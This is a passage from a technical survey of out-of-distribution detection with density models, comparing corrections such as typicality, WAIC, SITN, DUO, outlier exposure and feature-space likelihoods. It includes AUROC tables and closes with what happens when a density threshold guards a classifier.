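| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.02% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 6% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.874 | 0.03% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.528 | 5% | 6% |

Out of 10,000 house numbers, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 7,100 with the correction, up from about 2 without it. It would still pass 85% of new objects from the same source as CIFAR-10, so an engineer who tested it only on house numbers might well conclude wrongly that it works. The detector in the last row is practically useless, since it rejects 6% of the new objects and 5% of the familiar ones.

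The second CIFAR collection stands in here for a held-out class such as trucks, though imperfectly, because some classes in the two collections resemble each other. The result is still what one would expect, since the correction removes the advantage that simple images have, and the images in the second collection never had that advantage.

### Rejecting suspiciously high likelihoods

For a single input, the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues uses the distance between the input's negative log-likelihood and the training average $\hat H$:

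$$T(x) = \left|\,-\log p(x) - \hat H\,\right|$$

The test assumes that unseen inputs have unusual likelihoods in one direction or the other.

This test works fairly well where the likelihood is strongly inverted. Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.790 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.421 for CIFAR-10 against faces, below the plain likelihood's 0.496. The likelihoods of faces lie in the middle of the range for CIFAR-10 photographs, so faces look more typical than many of the photographs. The test ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most anomalous inputs. CIFAR-10 has such a broad range of likelihoods that its simplest images are further from the average than most of SVHN's house numbers.

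Kamkari and colleagues, whose geometric explanation appeared earlier, combine the likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension, $\mathrm{LID}(x)$. In outline, the detector accepts an input only if both are high:

$$\log p(x) > \lambda \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{LID}(x) > \kappa$$

One correction accepts an input only if it has both a high likelihood and a high enough intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the input can vary under the model. A photograph with a plain background and a high likelihood passes if it can still vary in enough directions. Images of house numbers with equally high likelihoods fail the second condition if they are simpler. The rule assumes that unseen inputs with high likelihoods have a low intrinsic dimension, so it can't detect a new object that is as complex as the training images and just as likely.

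The method is also difficult to apply to newer models. For flows, it needs the full matrix of derivatives of the latent values with respect to the pixels, which has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10-sized image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this computation manageable for Glow but too demanding for modern flows trained by flow matching.

### Disagreement between models and refitting

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several models from different starting points and penalise disagreement between them:

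$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

Under the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), an input with a low value counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). The method assumes that the likelihoods assigned by different models vary more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

Choi and colleagues reported a WAIC AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but later results are much worse. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 on the same pair with five continuous flows, and the variances across their models overlapped heavily for familiar and unseen images. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 for clothing against digits with five PixelCNN++ models. On the genomes, WAIC scored 0.628, hardly better than the plain likelihood at 0.626. If the over-generalisation comes from biases that all the models share, they will make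 similar errors on house numbers, and the variance between them will be small.

The formula also subtracts a variance from an average. Because the variance is in squared units, the relative size of the two terms depends on the unit chosen, which may account for some of the conflicting results. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing from bits to bits per dimension divides the average by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072 squared, so the correction almost vanishes.

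Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed for VAEs in 2020, compares the model with a version of itself refitted to the test input. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes the model on that one input and takes the log ratio

$$R(x) = \log p_{\theta(x)}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $\theta(x)$ are the parameters after fine-tuning. A VAE can only estimate these likelihoods. A high regret counts as OOD, on the assumption that refitting helps more with unfamiliar inputs than with familiar ones. Simple images gain no automatic advantage, because their likelihood is high both before and after. The method should miss a new object that the original model already predicts about as well as it predicts familiar ones, which is the usual situation with objects from the same source.

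Likelihood regret needs no outside data or second training set, but it requires an optimisation for every input. It does not appear in the main 2026 comparisons by Bomatter and colleagues, Kim and Yoon, or Javid and colleagues, which mostly cover flows and diffusion models.

### Testing whether the latent values look like noise

Since a flow's latent values should follow a standard Gaussian, a CIFAR-10 photograph gives 3,072 values that should look like independent draws from the same bell curve. Bomatter and colleagues use this to test a single image with the statistics of a large sample. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), has three steps:

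1. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the share $\hat F(z)$ of latent values that are at most $z$ with the share $\Phi(z)$ expected under a standard Gaussian, whose density is $\varphi(z)$. The denominator gives differences in the tails more weight:
$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = D\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\left(\hat F(z)-\Phi(z)\right)^2}{\Phi(z)\left(1-\Phi(z)\right)}\,\varphi(z)\,dz$$
2. A second statistic, $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$, divides the standard deviation of the power spectrum of the latent values by its mean. For independent noise the result is close to 1. Patterns that repeat across the image concentrate the power in a few frequencies and push it higher.
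3. The detector converts both statistics to quantiles among held-out legitimate images and uses the larger one as its score.

The two statistics detect properties that don't affect a Gaussian's log-density. For example, both reject the point where every latent value is 1, which a typicality test accepts.

The AUROC was 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.910 for CelebA against CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 against faces remained difficult, at 0.671. Bomatter and colleagues also tested the score on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. Its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood, and it was especially sensitive to snow (0.96) and JPEG compression (0.97). Adding snow to a picture of a dog doesn't change the object in it, so a user who only wants to catch new objects would count many of these detections as false alarms.

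The method assumes that unseen images leave visible structure in the latent values. Bomatter and colleagues did not test it with CIFAR-100 or a held-out class, so its sensitivity to new objects from the same source is unknown. They found that their flow fails to turn large plain backgrounds into proper noise, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, so the detector flags some legitimate images.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

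The finding that faint noise removes the inversion led Kim and Yoon to a correction called Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). Since nobody knows in advance which inputs are unseen, they add more noise to inputs that look less like the training data. An image classifier trained on ImageNet converts each image to a list of features, and $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between the features of the test image and those of any training image. The flow then scores

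$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\,(1-\lambda)^2\alpha^2 I\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Low similarity leads to more noise and thus to a lower likelihood. The correction assumes that the classifier's features can already tell unseen inputs from familiar ones.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SPEM raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But the similarity $\lambda$ alone, without any flow, reached 0.995. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, it scored 0.994. SPEM did not clearly beat the similarity score on any of their ten dataset pairs, and they do not claim that it does. The flow is mostly a complicated way of measuring the noise strength, which is set using the classifier's features.

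One test of whether the flow contributes anything replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, combining these numbers with the flow raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.816. But the plain likelihood of the same kind of flow reached 0.997 on this pair, so the noise destroyed most of the useful signal. All ten pairs consist of unrelated datasets, so the results don't show how SPEM would do on a held-out class.

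### How strongly a denoiser responds

Diffusion models offer another kind of score. Besides the average of the clean images that a noisy one could have come from, an ideal denoiser $D_p$ also provides their spread, which follows from how its output changes with the input:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D_p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t\epsilon$ is the noisy image. EigenScore, a 2026 method by Shoushtari and colleagues, computes its score from the eigenvalues of this covariance matrix, which measure the spread along the matrix's main directions.

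The two-sheet example of Javid and colleagues shows why this can work where denoising error fails. The unseen points halfway between the sheets are easy to denoise, but a noisy point there could have come from either sheet. If the sheets are a distance $\omega$ apart and the point came from the first with probability $\pi$, the variance across the gap is $\pi(1-\pi)\omega^2$. This is largest at $\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the denoising error is most misleading. The approach assumes that unseen inputs leave more doubt about the clean image than familiar inputs do.

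Javid and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in their detector DUO. They apply small changes to the noisy image in 32 random directions and record how an intermediate layer of the denoiser responds. The sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these responses, averaged over noise levels, gives a sensitivity score. After standardising it and the denoising error on legitimate images, they compute

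$$S_\gamma(x) = \gamma\,z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\,z_J(x)$$

where $z_R$ is the standardised denoising error, $z_J$ is the standardised sensitivity, and $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they also set from legitimate images. To choose the layer, they check which one best distinguishes legitimate images from rotated and upside-down copies. This requires no OOD data, but it does assume that unseen categories affect the network somewhat as rotation does.

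On a benchmark of 12 dataset pairs, DUO's average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the strongest of the earlier methods. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image and EigenScore took 9.48. In distinguishing ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, from SVHN and texture images, DUO reached 0.882 and EigenScore 0.732.

Only two of the 12 pairs, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the reverse, test new objects from the same source. On these two, DUO averages 0.767 and EigenScore 0.761. On the other ten, DUO averages 0.923 and EigenScore 0.854, so nearly all of DUO's advantage comes from the pairs of unrelated collections.

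Some of the high scores on unrelated collections may also be an artifact of image resizing. In an experiment cited by Bomatter and colleagues, Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath, another diffusion-based detector, on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead. The detector had apparently been picking up the blur from enlargement.

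The next table compares the scores on house numbers and on the two CIFAR collections. The first three rows come from Schirrmeister and colleagues and the rest from Javid and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. DDPM-OOD is a detector based on reconstruction error. The last column adds the two CIFAR figures, as an earlier section did for Glow. A sum of 1 means that the choice of training collection makes no difference to the ranking, and a sum of 2 means perfect detection both ways.

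| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Sum of the CIFAR figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (Glow) | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.492 | 1.01 |
| Likelihood corrected by PNG size | 0.754 | 0.573 | 0.441 | 1.01 |
| Ratio with general Glow | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.528 | 1.20 |
| Typicality | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 | 1.10 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.98 |
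| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 1.08 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 1.52 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 1.53 |

The PNG correction greatly raises the figure for house numbers but leaves the sum for the CIFAR collections unchanged. EigenScore and DUO improve the detection of new objects. If their scores were normally distributed with equal variance, both would catch about half of the CIFAR-100 images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 6% for Glow's likelihood. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the test set, they would catch only 13% or 14%. Training on a hundred classes probably makes the denoiser's output more uncertain even for images of those classes, so new objects stand out less. DUO also did poorly when trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on faces, at 0.544.

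### Testing many inputs at once

Detection is much easier if many inputs come from the same unseen source and the detector can score them together, which is why Nalisnick and colleagues designed their typicality test for batches. Averaging the scores of $M$ inputs leaves the gap between the mean scores of familiar and unseen inputs unchanged but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. An AUROC of 0.526, which PixelCNN++ had for CIFAR-100, corresponds to a gap of 0.09 standard deviations between single images. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 450 images to have an even chance of detecting it. If only a tenth of the batch were unseen, the gap would be a tenth as large and the batch would have to be 100 times larger.

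A single likelihood per input may not be the best thing to average. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution over many variables by repeatedly mixing and multiplying simple distributions over single variables. Each node of the circuit gives a likelihood for some part of the input. The method collects the likelihoods from selected nodes in a vector $L(x)$ and measures how far the average over a batch of $T$ inputs lies from the average that the circuit predicts:

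$$\Delta_T = \left\|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[L(x)]\,\right\|$$

The circuit's structure makes it possible to calculate the prediction exactly and a threshold approximately, without held-out data. The test misses unseen sources that leave the average likelihood of every part of the input unchanged.

Bhumika K and colleagues tested real unseen categories by training each circuit on one class from a dataset and using every other class in turn as OOD data. The table gives the share of batches that the detectors caught at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, for five tabular datasets and for handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

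| Inputs per batch | Tables, overall likelihood | Tables, node likelihoods | Digits, overall likelihood | Digits, node likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 54% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

With single inputs, the new score is worse than the ordinary likelihood. On the tables, its 4% detection rate is about the same as its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than chance. With ten inputs it is far better. The score therefore suits a laboratory that receives many samples from one source, but not a classifier that has to decide about each picture as it arrives.

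Larger batches also make the test more sensitive to the model's own errors. The threshold is correct for data drawn from the circuit, but real data never match it perfectly. With 1,000 inputs per batch, the test rejected 18% of legitimate batches of the small digits instead of 5%. For digits at the full 28 by 28 pixels, which are harder to model, it rejected 82%.

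## Changing the training or the features

The corrections in the previous section leave the learned density as it is. Other repairs change what the model learns by showing it examples to reject, restricting its architecture, or training it on another network's features instead of pixels. Some of these repairs detect new objects from the same source far better than any corrected score. But the best results come from networks whose training data probably included the supposedly unseen categories.

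### Showing the model what to reject

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training a detector on a large auxiliary collection of outliers, in the hope that it would then reject other unfamiliar inputs too. For a density model, the outliers enter through a margin loss. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), which applies the method to a RealNVP for mobile robots, writes out the full training objective. With $\ell(x) = -\log p(x)$, the model minimises

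$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x_n)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \gamma + \ell(x_n) - \ell(x_a)\right)\right]$$

where $x_n$ is a training input, $x_a$ is an outlier, $\gamma$ is the margin and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. The second penalises every pair in which the outlier doesn't cost at least $\gamma$ more than the training input. Suppose a photograph costs 10,600 bits, an outlier costs 9,000, and the margin is 500. The penalty is then 2,100 bits, and it reaches zero once the outlier costs 500 bits more than the photograph.

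This changes the assumption about what unseen inputs look like. The second term pulls the model's score towards the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the density of the outliers, whereas a plain likelihood threshold assumes a flat $q$. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that shows the same link for classifiers. With enough data, a classifier that learns to separate normal inputs from uniform noise ends up thresholding the density of the normal inputs. For camera images, random photographs are presumably a better guess than noise at what unseen inputs will look like.

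Hendrycks and colleagues tried the method on the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training a PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs and lower that of pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, CIFAR-10 then consistently had a higher likelihood than any of the other benchmark collections. Kirichenko's group trained its own flows to give low likelihood to only one collection at a time, and the effect did not carry over to others. The variety of the outliers probably explains the difference, though the two experiments also used different kinds of model.

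A varied collection may also contain the test categories. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same pool as 80 Million Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues also offer a set of 300,000 images with the CIFAR classes removed. Without this cleaning, training would lower the likelihood of some images the model should accept, and a test on CIFAR-100 would partly measure whether the model rejects what it was trained to reject.

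Liznerski and colleagues tested how strongly detection depends on the choice of outliers, using classifiers instead of density models. They treated one image class as normal and the others as anomalies, gave the classifier a single outlier image, and searched for the images that helped and hurt most. On ten ImageNet classes, the average AUROC was 0.755 with the best outlier and 0.263 with the worst. With 256 random outliers, the classifier already beat the earlier methods on a larger set of ImageNet classes. It needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes and only one was missing, as in a hold-out-class test. Random photographs did little to help detect defects in manufactured parts. Two methods that used them had AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.70, while the best method without them reached about 0.99.

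### What exposure costs a classifier

Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one that was also trained to give all ten classes equal probability on outliers. Training on outliers improved the detection of most semantic shifts. It did not help detect MNIST digits, probably because they look so unlike the outliers, which were natural images.

The exposed classifier also became less accurate on ordinary test images, and its accuracy fell by over 10% on images of familiar objects under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy photographs and pictures of the same classes from other collections. This is probably because the training rewarded uncertainty on a wide range of pictures that differ from CIFAR-10.

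A density model that screens inputs for a separate classifier can't lower the classifier's accuracy. But the same training could make the density model raise false alarms by rejecting blurred photographs of familiar objects. It is hard to guess from the classifier results how often this would happen.

Another option is to add an "unseen" class and train on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice. A bottle resembles a cup, while a hamster has more in common with a porcupine than with a cup or a skyscraper. Outliers are worth using if an engineer can collect ones similar to those the detector will later encounter, but a density detector is attractive mainly because it is meant to work without them.

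### Flows with a bottleneck

Changing the architecture requires no outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues wanted to block the two shortcuts that let coupling layers predict masked pixels. In the middle of each prediction network, they inserted a layer that reduces the signal to $l$ numbers and another that expands it again. If $l$ is small, the network can't copy the details of its input to its output.

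A RealNVP trained on clothing without the bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.108 against MNIST digits. With a bottleneck of size $l$ = 100, 50 or 10, clothing got higher likelihoods than digits, and the two sets of likelihoods overlapped less at 50 and 10 than at 100. The likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. With $l = 10$, the networks no longer predicted the masked parts of a digit accurately, and in the middle layers their predictions looked like pieces of clothing.

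The bottleneck helped less with colour images. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, reducing $l$ to as low as 30 raised the likelihoods of faces relative to those of house numbers, but house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues show these results as histograms and give no AUROC for the altered flows. The experiment is good evidence about the cause of the inversion but weaker evidence for a usable detector, particularly because it includes no new objects from the same source.

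### Densities of learned features

The other approach keeps the density model and changes its input. An encoder, usually a network trained for another purpose, converts each image $x$ into a list of features $z = \phi(x)$, and the density model learns $p(z)$. Li and colleagues argue that a detector should model a coarse description containing the attributes that separate unseen inputs from familiar ones, and ideally nothing else. An encoder can discard the local pixel detail that dominates an ordinary image likelihood, which an invertible change of coordinates cannot do.

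Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVPs on the features of an EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUROCs before and after were:

| Trained on | Unseen | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |

There are 1,792 features, more than half the number of pixel values, so having fewer dimensions does not fully explain the improvement. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with the last row's AUROC of 0.733 would catch only about 22% of house numbers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

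The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of density model. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted diffusion models to features of ImageNet photographs and computed likelihoods by integrating the differential equation. The table shows AUROCs for three encoders trained without labels. ImageNet-O is the only near-OOD dataset of the four they tested.

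| Encoder | Its training data | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 0.664 | 0.414 | 0.638 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 0.860 | 0.993 | 0.932 |

MAE and DINO have the same architecture, number of features and training images, so the large gap between them must come from how they learned. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, much as a coupling layer predicts masked pixels, and with its features the likelihood is even inverted on wildlife photographs. A nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no density model, came within three percentage points of the diffusion likelihood's average for each encoder.

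Järve and colleagues tested their latent diffusion model, mentioned in an earlier section, on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. As encoders, they used ResNet-18 classifiers trained only on the legitimate classes. The figures are average AUROCs on near-OOD collections, and the last column gives the best result among six established methods that used the same encoders.

| Trained on | Diffusion likelihood | Simple Gaussian | Best established method |
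|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |

The likelihood is competitive on CIFAR-10 but hardly better than chance on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, where a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features does much better. Using only the final Gaussian term of the likelihood, without the volume term, raised the AUROC to 0.894 on CIFAR-10 but only to 0.591 on ImageNet-200.

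Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed longer training to capture 200 classes. Other methods did better, which shows that the features contain useful information that the likelihood doesn't reflect. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Ding and colleagues got much better results with a diffusion model of features from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Differences in encoders, training and test collections could each explain part of the gap between the two studies.

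More recent encoders do better still. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared two detectors on the features of many pretrained networks. One fits a single Gaussian to all the features and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

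where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training features. This is a density detector, because the Gaussian's log-density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}S(z)$ plus a constant. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether the slope and curvature of the log-density stand in their usual proportion. As the networks improved, both detectors became more accurate and the gap between them nearly disappeared.

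With DINOv3-L, a large encoder trained without labels, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the pair on which the corrected scores did worst. Barkley and colleagues also shrank all images to the lowest resolution before enlarging them, so the detector could not rely on the blur that had inflated some earlier results.

The best encoder may depend on the kind of shift, which an engineer may not know in advance. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore combines several encoders that differ in their sensitivity to semantic and covariate shifts.

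### Dogs that land on cats

A classifier's features may not include what distinguishes a new object. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A detector that fitted a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, had an AUROC of 0.537. By the same calculation as before, it would detect between 6% and 7% of the dogs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

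The classifier did not need to learn the difference between cats and dogs, because any feature that separates animals from vehicles is enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck. Dogs share that feature. A flow trained on pixels receives all the information about the dog but gives it little weight in the likelihood, whereas here the encoder discards much of that information before it reaches the density model.

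The repair moves the failure from the first premise of the density argument to the second. Even if the density of the features were estimated perfectly, as the first premise requires, dogs would still lie where the true density is high, because cats are there. No score computed from the features can separate two categories that have the same features.

To see how often this happens with larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unseen images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points below perfect. They call this gap irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

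Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than this linear classifier because they have no way to identify which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the unseen images to choose the most useful principal components, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks. But components chosen for one unseen collection worsened detection of others. For instance, using the 32 strongest components of the ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features improved a vision transformer's detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened its detection of textures and wildlife.

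### What the encoder has already seen

A pretrained encoder may avoid the dog problem because its training data included dogs. EfficientNet was trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, and the large encoders were trained on collections that must include nearly every everyday object. If such an encoder supplies the features for a density model of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, part of the system has already been trained on dogs, even though the density model has not.

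Li and colleagues found signs of this effect when they compared 54 classifiers. Some of the most accurate networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplies the ImageNet-OOD pictures, before learning the standard thousand classes. These networks were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures than the other highly accurate networks, although their ordinary accuracy hardly differed. The study used the classifier's confidence as the score, but a density fitted to the same features could benefit in the same way.

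Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, use the term PT-OOD for inputs that lie outside the task's classes but resemble the pretraining data. Liznerski and colleagues worry that this resemblance may make benchmark results with pretrained networks spurious, and they omit the ImageNet comparison for methods whose networks had trained on ImageNet.

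One detector uses CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and needs no further training images. It checks, for example, whether a picture fits the caption "a photo of a cat" better than "a photo of something". Its average AUROC was 0.985 with each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the normal one, but only 0.590 on MNIST digits. The paper defends its use of CLIP by noting that CLIP's developers removed data that overlapped with the test collections and found only an insignificant drop in performance on average. This is reassuring about copies of test images, but trucks, for instance, are still not an unseen category, because CLIP would still have learned from many other pictures of them.

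The results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 show how much changing the training or the features could matter. The last column again assumes normally distributed scores with equal variance and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Data behind the features | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | none, uses pixels | 0.492 | 5% |
| DUO | CIFAR-100 only | 0.657 | 14% |
| Latent diffusion likelihood | CIFAR-100 with labels | 0.731 | 22% |
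| ReSCOPED with DINOv3-L | very large image collection | 0.943 | 72% |

The last detector is by far the best, but its encoder is also far larger and it uses a different score, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from having seen the CIFAR-10 categories before. Pretraining does not explain every success, since the encoders of Järve and colleagues had trained only on legitimate classes and their likelihood still separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 far better than Glow's did. DINO had also trained only on ImageNet, the legitimate data in its test.

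For many users the confound is harmless. A system that screens everyday photographs will mostly process everyday objects, so it benefits from an encoder trained on them. The results are less informative about objects that were also absent from the pretraining data, such as a new kind of vehicle or a rare defect. Testing that would require removing the held-out category from the encoder's training data too, which is expensive for a large encoder. In some fields, it is more practical to split the data by discovery date. In the genome benchmark, for example, researchers could train the encoder only on the bacteria that were discovered first.

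## What goes wrong when a density threshold guards a classifier

Suppose a system sorts photographs into nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except trucks, and screens its inputs with a density model. The density model gives a photograph of a truck about 3.5 bits per dimension, which is ordinary for a photograph from this source, so the truck passes the threshold. The classifier then has to divide its probability among nine wrong labels, and may well give most of it to "automobile". Whatever uses the label receives a normal-looking answer. The system logs no error, because only someone who knew that the picture showed a truck could identify one.

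### Twenty unseen inputs in a thousand

Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs belong to unseen categories and the threshold has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector rejects about 49 of the 980 legitimate inputs, however good the density model is. How many of the other 20 it catches depends on how well the likelihoods separate the two groups. The table assumes normally distributed scores with equal variance.

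| Likelihoods | AUROC | Unseen caught | Unseen admitted | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good separation | 0.9 | 11 | 9 | 49 | 19% |
| Complete overlap | 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 49 | 2% |
| Strong inversion | 0.072 | 0 | 20 | 49 | 0% |

When the overlap is complete, a person who reviews the 50 rejected inputs finds one unseen object on average, the same as in 50 inputs picked at random. The admitted inputs are no safer, since 2% of them are still unseen. Even the detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would have to reject about 425 legitimate inputs to catch 19 of the 20 unseen ones.

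The three detectors raise similar numbers of alarms (60, 50 and 49 per thousand inputs), so an engineer can't discover the failure by watching the alarms. The engineer has to test with unseen categories or review inputs that the detector admitted.

### Unseen categories admitted silently

Medical imaging provides the most direct measurements. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, used six image collections and left some classes out of the training data for each. In the collections with two classes, the split was between healthy and diseased. They tested Glow's likelihood on the left-out classes and on images from the other collections. They also tested a score of their own, which adds up a diffusion model's noise estimates over five steps and measures how the estimates change along the way. The figures are AUROCs:

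| Collection | Glow, left-out classes | Glow, other collections | Diffusion score, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.339 | 0.454 | 0.896 |
| Skin | 0.539 | 0.237 | 0.773 |
| Pathology slides | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.921 |
| Tissue | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
| Pneumonia | 0.557 | 0.512 | 0.868 |
| COVID-19 | 0.654 | 0.090 | 0.893 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.354 | 0.833 |

Under the same assumptions as before, Glow would catch about 3 of 20 unseen inputs from the left-out COVID-19 classes, and the diffusion score would catch about 11. On blood cells, Glow would usually catch none. Glow does even worse on images from other collections, which should be easier to reject. The diffusion score is better than Glow on five of the collections, but not on tissue images.

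In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a wide range of detectors on chest X-rays. They trained on ten lung and heart findings and held out four (cardiomegaly, nodule, mass and pneumothorax). They even tuned the detectors on examples of one held-out condition before testing them on the other three. Half of the test images showed unseen conditions, so guessing would be right half the time. No detector did significantly better than that across all repeated trials, on either frontal or side views. The benchmark included a VAE's reconstruction error and a Gaussian density of classifier features, but no plain likelihood of the pixels. The results therefore show how hard the task is for related scores, but don't isolate a fault of density models.

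Pathogen identification has the same problem. At the detection rate calculated earlier for Ren and colleagues' genome benchmark, a likelihood threshold would catch about one in 10 DNA fragments from newly discovered bacteria, and the classifier would label the rest as known bacteria.

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a picture containing a tiger to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene. The network had not been trained on tigers, and it labelled this one "person" with high confidence. A car would presumably brake for a person, so this mistake might be harmless. Labelling lost cargo as road, an example from Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) in *DenseHybrid*, would be much worse.

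The experiments showed misses directly, but none traced an injury to an input that the threshold let through, so the wrong treatments and collisions that could follow are inferred.

### Excellent scores for plain inputs

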